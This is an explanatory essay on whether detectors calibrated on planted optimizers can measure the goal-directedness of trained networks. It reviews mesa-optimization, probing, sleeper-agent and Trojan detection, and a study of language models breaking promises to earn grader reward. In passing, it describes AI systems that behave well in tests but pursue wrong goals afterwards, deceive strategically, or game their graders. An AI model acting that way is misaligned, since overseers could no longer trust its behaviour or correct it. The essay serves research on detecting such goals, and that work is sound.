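# Do detectors built on planted search measure the goal-directedness of trained AI systems?

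## What are planted search and graded goal-directedness?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Engineers choose how to score its outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the outputs score well. The trained network may play a game or write software very competently, but its makers cannot tell by looking at the numbers whether it steers towards a particular outcome, or which one. This matters for safety because a network that steers towards the wrong outcome can behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Some researchers therefore try to find a network's goals by examining its internal computation.

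To check a method for finding a network's goals, researchers need networks whose goals they already know. Suppose a team builds fifty small networks that each generate possible plans, score them against an objective the team chose, and carry out the best one. The method finds the objective in all fifty, but finds nothing in a network trained in the ordinary way to play a game. Researchers do run tests like this. *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes embedding rewards in toy models and testing whether the tools could recover them. It was very easy to find how the planning worked in the early models, but the speaker now thinks those models were unrealistic.

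The team can't tell from the method's negative result whether the game-playing network has a goal. The network may have no goal in any interesting sense and be only a collection of learned responses (on seeing this pattern, press that button), in which case the method gave the right answer. But it may also steer towards an outcome quite dependably without ever listing possible plans, and then the method missed the goal. The perfect score on the fifty networks doesn't settle the matter, because all fifty list plans.

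### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

The fifty networks fit the definition of an optimizer that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Under this definition, an optimizer is a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. A planning program is an optimizer, and so is the training procedure, which searches through possible settings of the network's parameters. When training happens to produce a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

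A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one its trainers scored. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that searches for a good answer, for instance by planning, rather than memorizing a good output for each situation. Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso, in slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. Explicit search, then, is a computation that generates several candidate actions or plans, scores them against an objective and picks the best. A planted optimizer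 is a network deliberately built or trained to pursue a known objective in this way. A search detector is a method that reports whether a network contains explicit search, and whose accuracy researchers have established on planted optimizers.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings because a definition based on behaviour alone would include every object, since any object maximizes the objective of doing exactly what it does. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm to do so. Its designer did the optimizing.

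Hubinger gave more reasons in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). He wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Training favours some internal structures over others, such as simpler ones, so he needed to know what an optimizer looks like inside. (He thought training does favour optimizers, since search is a fairly simple procedure that generalizes well.) Filan objected that training selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour might be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that training selects mostly on behaviour, but replied that behaviour in training is compatible with too many possibilities. A network with an internal objective can behave identically in training to one with a bundle of heuristics, which are learned rules that map features of a situation to an action tendency without comparing candidate plans. He gave the example of a network that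 learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. Its behaviour in those mazes doesn't show whether it has learned to reach the exit or the arrow.

The maze argument shows only that behaviour *in training* is not enough to distinguish a network that heads for arrows from one that heads for exits. If the arrow is moved to the middle of a larger maze, as Hubinger himself suggests, behaviour does distinguish them. The new maze may still fail to distinguish an arrow-seeker that compares routes from one that has a very good set of rules for approaching green things. Whether that difference matters is a separate question, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) did not claim to have settled. Its ultimate worry, according to a footnote, is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and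 adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Anyone who uses a search detector to look for such objectives makes the same assumption.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition, which he thought covered only one of two things that people call optimization. In selection, a typical optimization algorithm constructs a candidate, gets feedback on its quality, tries again, and eventually outputs one choice. The rejected candidates have no consequences outside the search. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It takes only one path, using sensor readings to correct its course, and each correction changes which corrections it can make later.

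Selection and control call for different measurements. A selection process has explicit options and an explicit scoring function, so an observer can compare its output with a randomly drawn option. A controller takes only one path, so the observer must decide what else might have happened to say how strongly it optimizes. The observer may also have to guess the objective, since a controller need not contain one.

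Demski compared a series of examples, from a bottle cap to a chess program. A bottle cap has almost no sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant resembles a very complex thermostat and achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, though no part of it seems to represent a target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world but compute its course from formulas, without search. Of these examples, only the chess program meets the 2019 definition. It is a controller, because it has to play each game well move by move, but it chooses its moves by searching. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program in this series.

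At this stage Demski felt that selection and control were different types of thing rather than two ends of a scale, and he ended the post by saying he was still somewhat confused. A later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, introduces the continuum, which runs from searching to memorizing. It starts with brute-force search over a large space of strategies, followed by searches with shortcuts, and then methods such as Newton's, which still iterate but exploit the structure of the problem. After these come methods that compute the solution directly, as calculus often can, then decision trees, and finally lookup tables. Demski saw no principled place to draw a line and proposed not to draw one. He argued that a system that searches and a system that does not are equally concerning if they are equally effective at steering towards a bad outcome.

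Demski's argument depends on the phrase "equally effective", and he supplied much of the case against it himself. He asked why a network would learn highly effective strategies for an objective it wasn't trained on. If it picks up one bad habit, there is little reason to expect the next to push in the same direction, unless the network has compressed its strategies into an explicitly represented objective. He did not find this objection decisive, because realistic networks compress what they learn, and compressed strategies can generalize the wrong way. Another researcher, Richard Ngo, objected that the broader category included any highly competent policy, and Demski narrowed it to exclude systems that, roughly, aim at nothing beyond their present output.

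### Many drives instead of one objective

Shard theory, which began as an account of people, offers a more specific picture of how a system could pursue outcomes without one fixed objective. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are influences on decisions, formed by past reward and activated by particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke, grow stronger. After enough such events, the person has a drive towards friendship that becomes active in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such a drive a shard.

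Proponents of shard theory apply it to machines too. Filan, introducing Pope on AXRP (2023), described it as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. The overview *Shard Theory* presents it as a research programme on how the pattern of rewards shapes the values of any reinforcement-learning agent, artificial or human.

On this view, several shards produce behaviour together. Pope and Turner compare the process to bidding: an active juice shard bids for plans that lead to juice, and may bid against plans that do not, while other shards bid for other things. Because the shards bid on plans, an agent made of them may foresee consequences and even compare alternatives, which a bare heuristic never does. But the agent lacks a single stored objective that stays the same across situations. A search detector that looks for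 such an objective might miss this agent even though the agent plans.

### What "graded" means

Graded goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour brings about some outcome across varied conditions, however the system computes that behaviour. For example, one agent in Hubinger's mazes might reach the green arrow only in mazes of the size it trained on. Another might also reach it in larger mazes, find a new route when someone blocks the old one, and succeed on nearly every attempt. The second agent is more goal-directed with respect to the arrow, and we can tell this from their behaviour alone.

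That judgement was based on how many contexts the pursuit extends to, how well it withstands disturbance, and how consistently it occurs. A system can score high on some of these and low on others. A thermostat, for example, is robust and consistent about temperature in one room but does nothing anywhere else. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the company Conjecture, approvingly quotes a definition by Alex Flint in which withstanding disturbance is central. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a broad range of starting points, despite perturbations. A set of shards could score anywhere on a scale of goal-directedness. The agent looks strongly goal-directed if its shards mostly push the same way in most situations, but not if they pull against each other. Researchers have proposed several formulas for quantifying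 goal-directedness.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats one kind of goal pursuit in this graded way. It studies whether language models act on beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, teaching one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise. With an earlier training snapshot of OpenAI's o3, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%, a gap of 16 points. With a late snapshot, which had no safety training, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. A yes-or-no verdict would have hidden that growth. The paper also defines reward-seeking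 over a specified range of inputs, because a model may reason about graders in one kind of task and not in another. The definition is not purely behavioural, since it requires the model to represent the grader in some form.

Behaviour can also be misleading evidence of an agent's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing to reach the arrow may be pursuing it incompetently. An agent with bad goals may behave well for as long as that serves those goals. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of the network's internals.

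### Reading a network's activations

Such an examination usually starts from activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from those activations after the network itself has been trained. In the standard example, Li and colleagues probed a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that their best probes recovered the content of individual squares with an error of about 2%, while the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network with random parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on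 the edited board. This result indicates that the network used the information, which a successful probe alone cannot establish.

The same case shows that a probe can miss information that a network contains. Linear probes, the simplest kind, could read the board only when the researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours", not "black" and "white", the labels any human would try first. *Searching for Search* makes the same point about detecting search. An experimenter may believe she is testing whether a network proposes candidate plans, when she is testing whether it proposes them in a format her probe can read. The candidates might not even be plans. A chess player often searches through threats that any good plan must meet, and a network might do the same. This makes the imaginary team's null result even weaker, since the game-playing network could be searching in a form that none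 of the fifty planted networks used.

Planting can mislead in the opposite direction by making the goal too easy to find. Anthropic found that probes could detect "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave badly when they encounter a trigger. These are model organisms, meaning models that researchers train to have a known unwanted trait so they can test methods on them. Anthropic suspected that the trait stood out so clearly partly because it had been implanted, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

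### Two things under one name

Psychologists often measure properties that nobody can observe directly. They call the property that a measurement is meant to capture a construct, and distinguish it from the score. Intelligence, for example, is the construct that an intelligence test score is meant to capture. In 1904 Edward Thorndike warned against the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Two questionnaires may both be titled "anxiety" even though one measures lasting temperament and the other measures the effects of a bad week. Psychologists usually guard against this mistake by comparing scores. Measures of one construct should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other constructs (discriminant validity).

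"Goal-directed" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that a network runs explicit search over an objective, or that its behaviour brings about an outcome across many conditions. Calibrating a detector on planted cases does not remove the ambiguity, because what the detector measures depends on what researchers plant. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models with known targets, but they then measured a change in behaviour.

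Research on deception faces a closely related problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The poker player acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. The dog may only have learned that whining opens doors, and one way to find out is to see whether it gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. Both mislead someone, but the two behaviours may have little in common internally, and Smith et al. note that a perfect detector of strategic deception might miss the reflexive kind entirely.

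They can accept that because developers can find reflexive deception by watching what a model does and correct it with ordinary training. A detector is needed mainly for strategic deception, which might evade such checks. Someone who builds search detectors could similarly argue that goal pursuit without search will show up in ordinary testing. But that argument works only if systems that do not search are easier to catch or less capable of harm, which Demski doubted.

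## What does a detector trained on planted search respond to?

Before getting any results, the imaginary team with the fifty planning networks planted an objective, labelled each network as a searcher or a non-searcher, chose something to measure inside the networks, set a threshold on that measurement, and counted hits and false alarms. Each of these five choices involved an assumption about what search is like.

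### The five choices

Planting an objective also means choosing how the system will pursue it. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) used agents that collect objects on a small grid to train a network that predicts behaviour, not to test a search detector. The researchers knew the agents' objectives exactly, because they gave each agent a fixed reward function, usually with nearly all the reward on one object. The agents plan by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how much reward an agent can still collect from each square. Once the estimates settle, the agent moves towards the better squares. Value iteration never lays out a whole route, so a detector that looks for candidate routes would find none in these agents, although they act optimally.

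Labels can be just as debatable. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) sorted four agents mainly by the algorithm that trained them in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. All four played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. MuZero and Thinker count as explicit planners because they try out moves in a learned simulation of the game. DRC has no such simulation but plays better with more computation, so it counts as an implicit planner. IMPALA counts as a non-planner because its algorithm has no planning component and agents of its type usually do badly at planning games. Chung and colleagues left the study of the circuits inside the networks to future work.

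Chung and colleagues then trained a predictor to guess each agent's next five actions, counting a guess as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the predictor scored 40% when it saw only the current state and action, and 87% when it also saw the sequence of moves that MuZero had simulated most often. The hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA each gave a moderate improvement, but the researchers could not tell whether those activations contained plans or just described the board more conveniently. The large gain came when the predictor could read a plan that the agent's own software had written out, and a trained network does not provide such a plan.

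A detector for ordinary networks therefore needs some other internal signal. It can look for several candidate plans that the network represents at once, for a score on each plan that determines which one the network carries out, or for repeated computation that improves a plan from one round to the next. It can also look for a separable goal variable, which is a part of the network that specifies the target and that an engineer could change without damaging anything else.

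In practice these signals become much more specific. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives a checklist of signs of planning in game-playing agents. Some items would apply to almost any planner: the agent represents consequences several steps ahead, refines its plan over rounds of computation, and revises it when a route is blocked or inferior. Other items concern the format of the information, which should be recoverable from the cell states of a ConvLSTM (a recurrent network for grid-like inputs, which runs the same layers repeatedly) and by a probe that reads one small area at a time. This fits the Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which holds its plan as a map of future movements over squares rather than a list of actions. A planner with a different architecture could fail both format items.

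A detector's results depend as much on the tool as on the format. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for planning in small language models. Every method based on directions in the residual stream, the running total that a language model's layers add to, found factual recall but not planning. The researchers did find planning in the same models when they used sparse features, components that a second network extracts from the activations. A probe's designer also decides how far ahead it looks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier probing work on predicting future words always fixed that distance in advance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) got inconclusive results from its own probes, and describes a probe as measuring how well a chosen predictor can recover a target that the researcher specified by hand.

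After choosing a signal, the team has to set a threshold for it. A probe will usually recover something, so researchers need to estimate what it would recover without any planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used general text as a negative control. Its probes predicted later tokens (words or pieces of words) from the activations at an earlier one. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead it overlapped with that of a baseline that uses only token frequency. This control gives a sensible floor for that measurement. For a search detector, the control should be a network that is good at its task but does not search, and a team can only be sure it has one if it already knows how to recognize search. If it uses untrained networks instead, its threshold may separate competent networks from incompetent ones, whether or not they search.

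The last step is to report how often the detector is right. TrojAI, a research programme on Trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and sets off with a trigger), did this on a large scale. Its teams built detectors for networks with known labels, and the programme scored them partly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen planted network above a randomly chosen clean one. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), teams in one round struggled with networks that had fewer output classes or were trained with higher learning rates, among other characteristics, but the analysis of an earlier round had reached different conclusions. The learning rate is a training setting and has nothing to do with whether someone planted a Trojan, so a detector that is accurate on one collection of networks may be less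 accurate on networks trained differently.

Even if a detector's hit rate carried over to trained networks, it would only measure how often the detector catches the planted kind of search. Suppose a detector flags 98% of planted searchers and 2% of controls. Suppose also that a quarter of the trained networks that dependably pursue an outcome use the planted kind of search, and that the detector flags the rest at the same rate as controls. It will then flag about 26% of these networks (0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.02). Nobody knows what proportion really use the planted kind of search, and calibrating the detector on planted networks can't reveal it.

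### Decoding the Game of Life and chess

One research team tried to read a network's plans without specifying in advance what the plans would contain. The team guessed that a network that plans might represent the future states it considers in the same format as the present state. If so, a decoder trained to reconstruct the present state from early activations should reconstruct those future states from later activations.

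The team first tried this on the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each step by simple rules about their neighbours. Small recurrent networks learned to predict from a starting grid how many cells would be alive two to four steps later. The decoder learned to reconstruct only starting grids, with additional training to make its output look realistic. When the team applied it to later rounds of the networks' computation, the grids it produced had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true later grids, depending on the set-up.

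The decoder recovered states that it hadn't been trained to recover, but these networks don't search. Each grid in the Game of Life has exactly one successor, so the network has no moves to compare. The decoder found a simulation of the future, which a planner may need but which can also exist without planning. The team also made decoding easier by training the network's cell-counting part on the starting grid, to encourage the network to use one format from beginning to end.

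For a more practical test, the team used an already trained chess network of the AlphaZero type and left its weights unchanged. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it combines a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a separate tree search that tries moves out. The team wanted to know whether the network also considers moves internally. They trained a decoder to recover the current board from the first layer, and the board after the predicted move from the last layer before the network's outputs split. From the layers in between, the decoder often produced something like the current board with pieces added or removed, seemingly at random. A few layers decoded to legal queen moves, but not consistently, and the additional training for realism made no noticeable difference.

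The researchers acknowledged that either the network did not search or their method missed the search. They suspected that real networks plan in more abstract terms, such as attacking on the king's side, which a decoder for whole boards can't express. There is some reason to take that seriously, because *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Jenner and colleagues, using probes built specifically for chess, found representations of good moves up to three half-moves ahead in a different network, Leela Chess Zero. The Game of Life result can't help decide between the two explanations, since those networks had no moves to consider and no need to represent anything more abstract than a grid.

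### Toy agents with a known target

The signals can diverge even in agents simple enough to write down completely. For example, a thermostat can be built as a tiny neural network whose input is the room temperature T and whose target is T\*. One hidden neuron computes how far the room is below the target, max(0, T\* − T), and the other computes how far it is above, max(0, T − T\*). The network turns on the heating if the first is larger and the air conditioning if the second is larger. The target is a number stored in the network, and an engineer who changes that number changes the temperature of the room. But the number is hard to identify because it need not equal the target temperature. If the engineer multiplies all the weights and biases leading into the hidden neurons by five and divides the weights leading out of them by five, a stored target of 20 degrees becomes 100, but the thermostat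 behaves exactly as before.

Another agent guides a mouse through a maze to a star. It simulates every sequence of moves up to some length, scores where each one ends, and picks the best. The score is −(|m_x − s_x| + |m_y − s_y|), where m and s are the positions of the mouse and the star, so it is highest, at zero, when the mouse is on the star. This agent is fully a planted optimizer, but it doesn't store its goal as a single number. The goal lies in how the formula combines the two positions, and the agent would head for a red gem instead if someone replaced the star's coordinates with the gem's. A detector for stored targets would flag the thermostat and might overlook the maze agent, while a detector for candidate plans would do the opposite.

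Other researchers have probed real maze-solving networks whose targets they knew. They compared a network that had learned to reach cheese with one that had learned to go to the top right corner and one with random parameters. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese best in the cheese-seeking network. Probes could also recover the mouse's position from those layers, but an irrelevant red gem was about as hard to locate as it was in the random network. The probes therefore picked out information that mattered to the network's task.

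That is encouraging, but any network that reaches the cheese needs information about where it is, whether the network compares routes or follows a rule. The researchers said that they could not yet tell an objective from other information that the network uses to choose actions. A probe score measures how easily a simple classifier can extract information about the cheese from a layer. The researchers had described the scores as a proxy for how much of this information a layer contains, but a commenter pointed out that this can't be right, because no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the original image.

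Isolating a goal in the weights has also proved difficult. One experimenter trained an agent on one reward, then on a second, and treated the resulting change in weights as a record of the new goal. Subtracting that change from the original agent's weights should then have produced an agent that avoided the second reward. After a little retraining to restore its competence, the agent showed no such tendency. The experimenter concluded that the second round of training had changed the agent's policy along with any goal it had, and that reversing a change in the weights need not reverse its effect.

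*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports partial success in redirecting a 5-million-parameter network that plays a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The authors had little success using probes to find and redirect the agent's intermediate goals. Adjusting weights worked better, and they found small sets of parameters that determine which rewards the agent pursues. They concluded that the agent has goal-dependent reflexes that can be at least partly redirected, but no long-range reasoning that could be. This is evidence against treating retargetability (how easily changing a few variables redirects competent behaviour) as a sign of search.

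Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the speaker in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, found his early toy models easy to interpret but came to think they were unrealistic. He moved on to training a Sokoban network, where he hoped probes would find candidate plans and evaluations of how well each plan serves the objective. This is the standard picture of search, and it may be correct for that network. But if a designer builds a toy model to match that picture, a successful probe confirms only that the probe works when the picture is true.

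### Xu and Rivera's classifier

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, labelled policies by how they had produced them, which avoided assumptions about internal structure. They worked mainly with Markov decision processes, simple worlds made up of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A policy in such a world is a table that gives one action for each state. Xu and Rivera produced some policies by choosing every action at random, and others by drawing random rewards and computing a policy that was optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards. In a sparse version, they put rewards on only some of the states or transitions.

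They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as a ratio:

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policy)

A policy has a high G if it is optimal for many different reward functions, relative to how often it would turn up by chance. A world with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible policies, so a policy that is optimal for one in a thousand random reward functions has a G of about 1,049. If it is optimal for only one in ten million, G is about 0.1.

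Nobody can go through all the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They train it to tell reward-derived policies from random ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, Bayes' theorem gives G = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means a G of 9. G depends only on the policy, so a lookup table copied from a planner gets the same score as the planner, even though the table doesn't search.

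In their main experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 worlds with 10 states and 4 actions, in which every state had at least one action that stayed put. They solved half the worlds for rewards and gave the other half random policies. The most useful feature for distinguishing sparse-reward policies from random ones was whether the policy stayed put in a state, which they call a self-loop. The second was the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and the third was how long the policy takes to fall into a repeating cycle. The classifier rated policies with fewer self-loops and more reachable states as more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera connect this with earlier work by Turner and colleagues, in which optimal policies tend to keep options open. The features describe what a policy does in its world, so this classifier is closer to a behavioural measure than to a search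 detector.

In an appendix, Xu and Rivera make a more direct comparison with search, using a small game about driving a taxi. They expected policies that used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out sequences of moves, to look more goal-directed than policies that used a learned table of action values. The classifier rated them about equally, though less confidently. This result is hard to interpret because they had also mixed tree-search policies into the training data to remove a possible bias, which may have taught the classifier to ignore search. They call these tests inconclusive.

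The classifier failed outright on another test in the appendix. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each taxi policy so that it got stuck in loops. This should have made the policy less coherent, but the ratings hardly changed. The ratings also stayed the same when they changed every action but kept the set of states where the policy stayed put. They took this as strong evidence that the classifier was tracking something like how often a policy stays put. In the 10-state worlds, staying put had been a useful clue to whether a policy came from rewards, but a policy can keep moving without making progress.

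Finally, Xu and Rivera tried to extend the method to a language model, Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, computing the loss (the error that training reduces) on every token for some copies (dense) and on only one or ten random tokens per text for others (sparse). They then trained a classifier to tell sparse-loss from dense-loss training using the copies' activations, and tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. The classifier ranked the three kinds of copy correctly, with the ten-token copies in the middle, and they report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss. It also labelled a model trained on human preferences as sparse about 66% of the time, which they regard as a tentative sign that the classifier generalizes.

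This classifier most likely measures how much of the text the loss covered. In a decision process, sparse rewards can make looking ahead useful, because an agent may have to cross many unrewarded states to reach a rewarded one. Leaving tokens out of a language model's loss creates no comparable need. The model still predicts each token that counts toward the loss from the text before it, and training corrects that prediction immediately. A copy trained on one token per text also gets far less correction from each example, and that alone could leave a recognizable trace in its activations. The analogy was already weak, because Xu and Rivera's classifiers could not separate sparse-reward from dense-reward policies in the 10-state worlds.

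Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may be responding to features of fine-tuning in general, and that they have not shown that it works across different types of model. They also recognize that taking the classifier's labels from a training method assumes that the method produces goal-directed systems, which is what they wanted to find out.

### Reading a task from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a probe of internal states can detect goals at all. Two systems may both seek cheese and behave the same way but compute their actions in completely different ways, which philosophers call multiple realizability. There is then no reason to expect a probe trained on one system to work on the other. Goals may also depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse might always end up at the cheese but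 internally represent only something yellow.

To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating points from two bell-shaped clusters, but the clusters differed between tasks. They then tested whether another classifier could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful result, neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

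A more mundane explanation is that raw weights are hard to compare. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A single layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and the numbers multiply across layers. A classifier that receives the weights as one long list treats each ordering as a different network. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) identifies this as a serious obstacle for standard classifiers. One remedy it describes is to feed chosen inputs through each network and compare the outputs, which come in the same order for every network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes another, which is to treat equivalent sets of weights as the same.

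Classifiers can sometimes extract information from raw weights. In *MLDS* (2021), classifiers given flattened weights identified which of 5 sources a network's training data came from with up to 100% accuracy. With 100 sources, the best classifier was 46% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing. In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 networks and could infer much about each one's setup from a small run of consecutive weights. Neither study looked for goals, but the "goals" in Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment were also just two sets of training data, so their negative result may depend on their particular networks and classifiers.

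The result matters little for a typical probe of activations, because researchers usually train such a probe on many inputs to one network, whose neurons stay in the same order. It matters more when a team trains a detector on fifty planted networks and applies it to a new one, because the neuron that carries a score in the first fifty may do something else in the new network. Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier largely avoided this problem because all its networks were fine-tuned copies of one model. A detector for unfamiliar networks would need a way to match their internal parts, and multiple realizability would still be a problem even with the neurons in the same order.

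### What counts as search?

Researchers have to define search before they can plant it. Rubi Hudson (2024) argues in *Searching for Searching for Search* that a narrow definition will miss the kind of search a network uses, and that a broad one will be too vague to test for. The post compares three procedures. One generates random options, scores them, and uses the best to guide the next round. Gradient descent keeps a single option and repeatedly adjusts it. Binary search starts with all the options and discards half of those remaining at each step. If a team planted only the first procedure, its detector might learn to detect sets of scored options and so miss search in a network that adjusts a single option.

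The options also vary. A network might search over actions, outcomes from which it works backwards, or intermediate points such as bottlenecks in a maze, and it might consider them one at a time or in groups. Hudson therefore defines search very inclusively, as a process that starts with some options, repeatedly uses them to produce new sets of options, and ends by choosing one action. On a generous reading, even a thermostat searches over "up" and "down". Hudson calls this definition useless because it doesn't tell anyone what to look for.

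A narrow definition at least gives the researcher something to test, but it fails if the network's procedure resembles nothing that people would have thought of. This is a real possibility, because a network has a limited number of steps in each pass and can only approximate a search that might run indefinitely. It would have to build the approximation out of heuristics. Hudson accordingly proposed looking for the substeps that different kinds of search have in common, and listed ten, without claiming that the list is complete:

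| Substep | What happens |
|---|---|
| Generating | New options appear |
| Eliminating | Some options drop out |
| Evaluating | Options receive scores |
| Comparing | Options receive a ranking, without explicit scores |
| Modifying | Some options change |
| Merging | A smaller set replaces several options and keeps only properties they already had |
| Splitting | A larger set replaces some options, the reverse of merging |
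| Thinking | The options stay the same while the treatment of the input changes |
| Rearranging | The options stay the same while their grouping or order changes |
| Selecting | Later steps use only some of the options, or the process makes its final choice |

The substeps of search are easier to define than search as a whole. A researcher who found one could use it to look for others, and could watch them begin to combine during training. Some substeps overlap, since merging two options gives the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. *Searching for Searching for Search* nevertheless claims that finding a substep such as evaluating or modifying would be strong evidence of search.

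That seems too optimistic. An ordinary image classifier evaluates and selects when it scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score, but nobody would call it a planner. A detector of substeps would need further conditions, such as that the options are courses of action and that changing an option's score changes what the network does. Each added condition makes false alarms less likely but brings back the risk of missing an unfamiliar kind of search.

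Hudson wrote most of the post in 2022 and had become more doubtful by the time it appeared. In the published version, Hudson presents looking for substeps as only a way to reduce the difficulty, and suggests that searching for search may not be worth pursuing, partly because many procedures that count as search have no consistent objective. A team could correctly detect search in its game-playing network and still not know what objective the network is pursuing, or whether it would pursue the same one in the next game.

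## How is goal-directedness measured as a matter of degree?

Another way to find out what a system pursues is to ask how well a goal would explain its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people can explain the same system in more than one way. They can take the physical stance and predict its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics, or take the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent that will do whatever its supposed beliefs and desires recommend. On this view, an observer may attribute a goal to a system if the goal helps to predict what the system does, even if the system doesn't store the goal anywhere or compare plans.

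*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than with a desire to reach the ground, because the desire doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network that suggests moves and can play at a high level even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. Orseau and colleagues think that such a system strongly invites the intentional stance even if it is entirely reactive. A search detector should find nothing in the network if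 it is entirely reactive.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into competing hypotheses. A device hypothesis describes a system as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent hypothesis describes it as pursuing an objective. They give each kind a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' theorem to the observed behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

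M_g is the average probability of the behaviour under the agent hypotheses, and M_d is the average under the device hypotheses.

This was tried on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each move a device makes depends on its previous move and the contents of the cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of previous move and cell contents, and each can lead to any of four moves, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, but some proportion of its moves are mistakes.

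When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypotheses won overwhelmingly. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses won by about 940 to 1. On another trial the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the agent hypotheses won by almost 100,000 to 1. (The paper gives these two results as differences in log-probability, of 6.85 and 11.49.)

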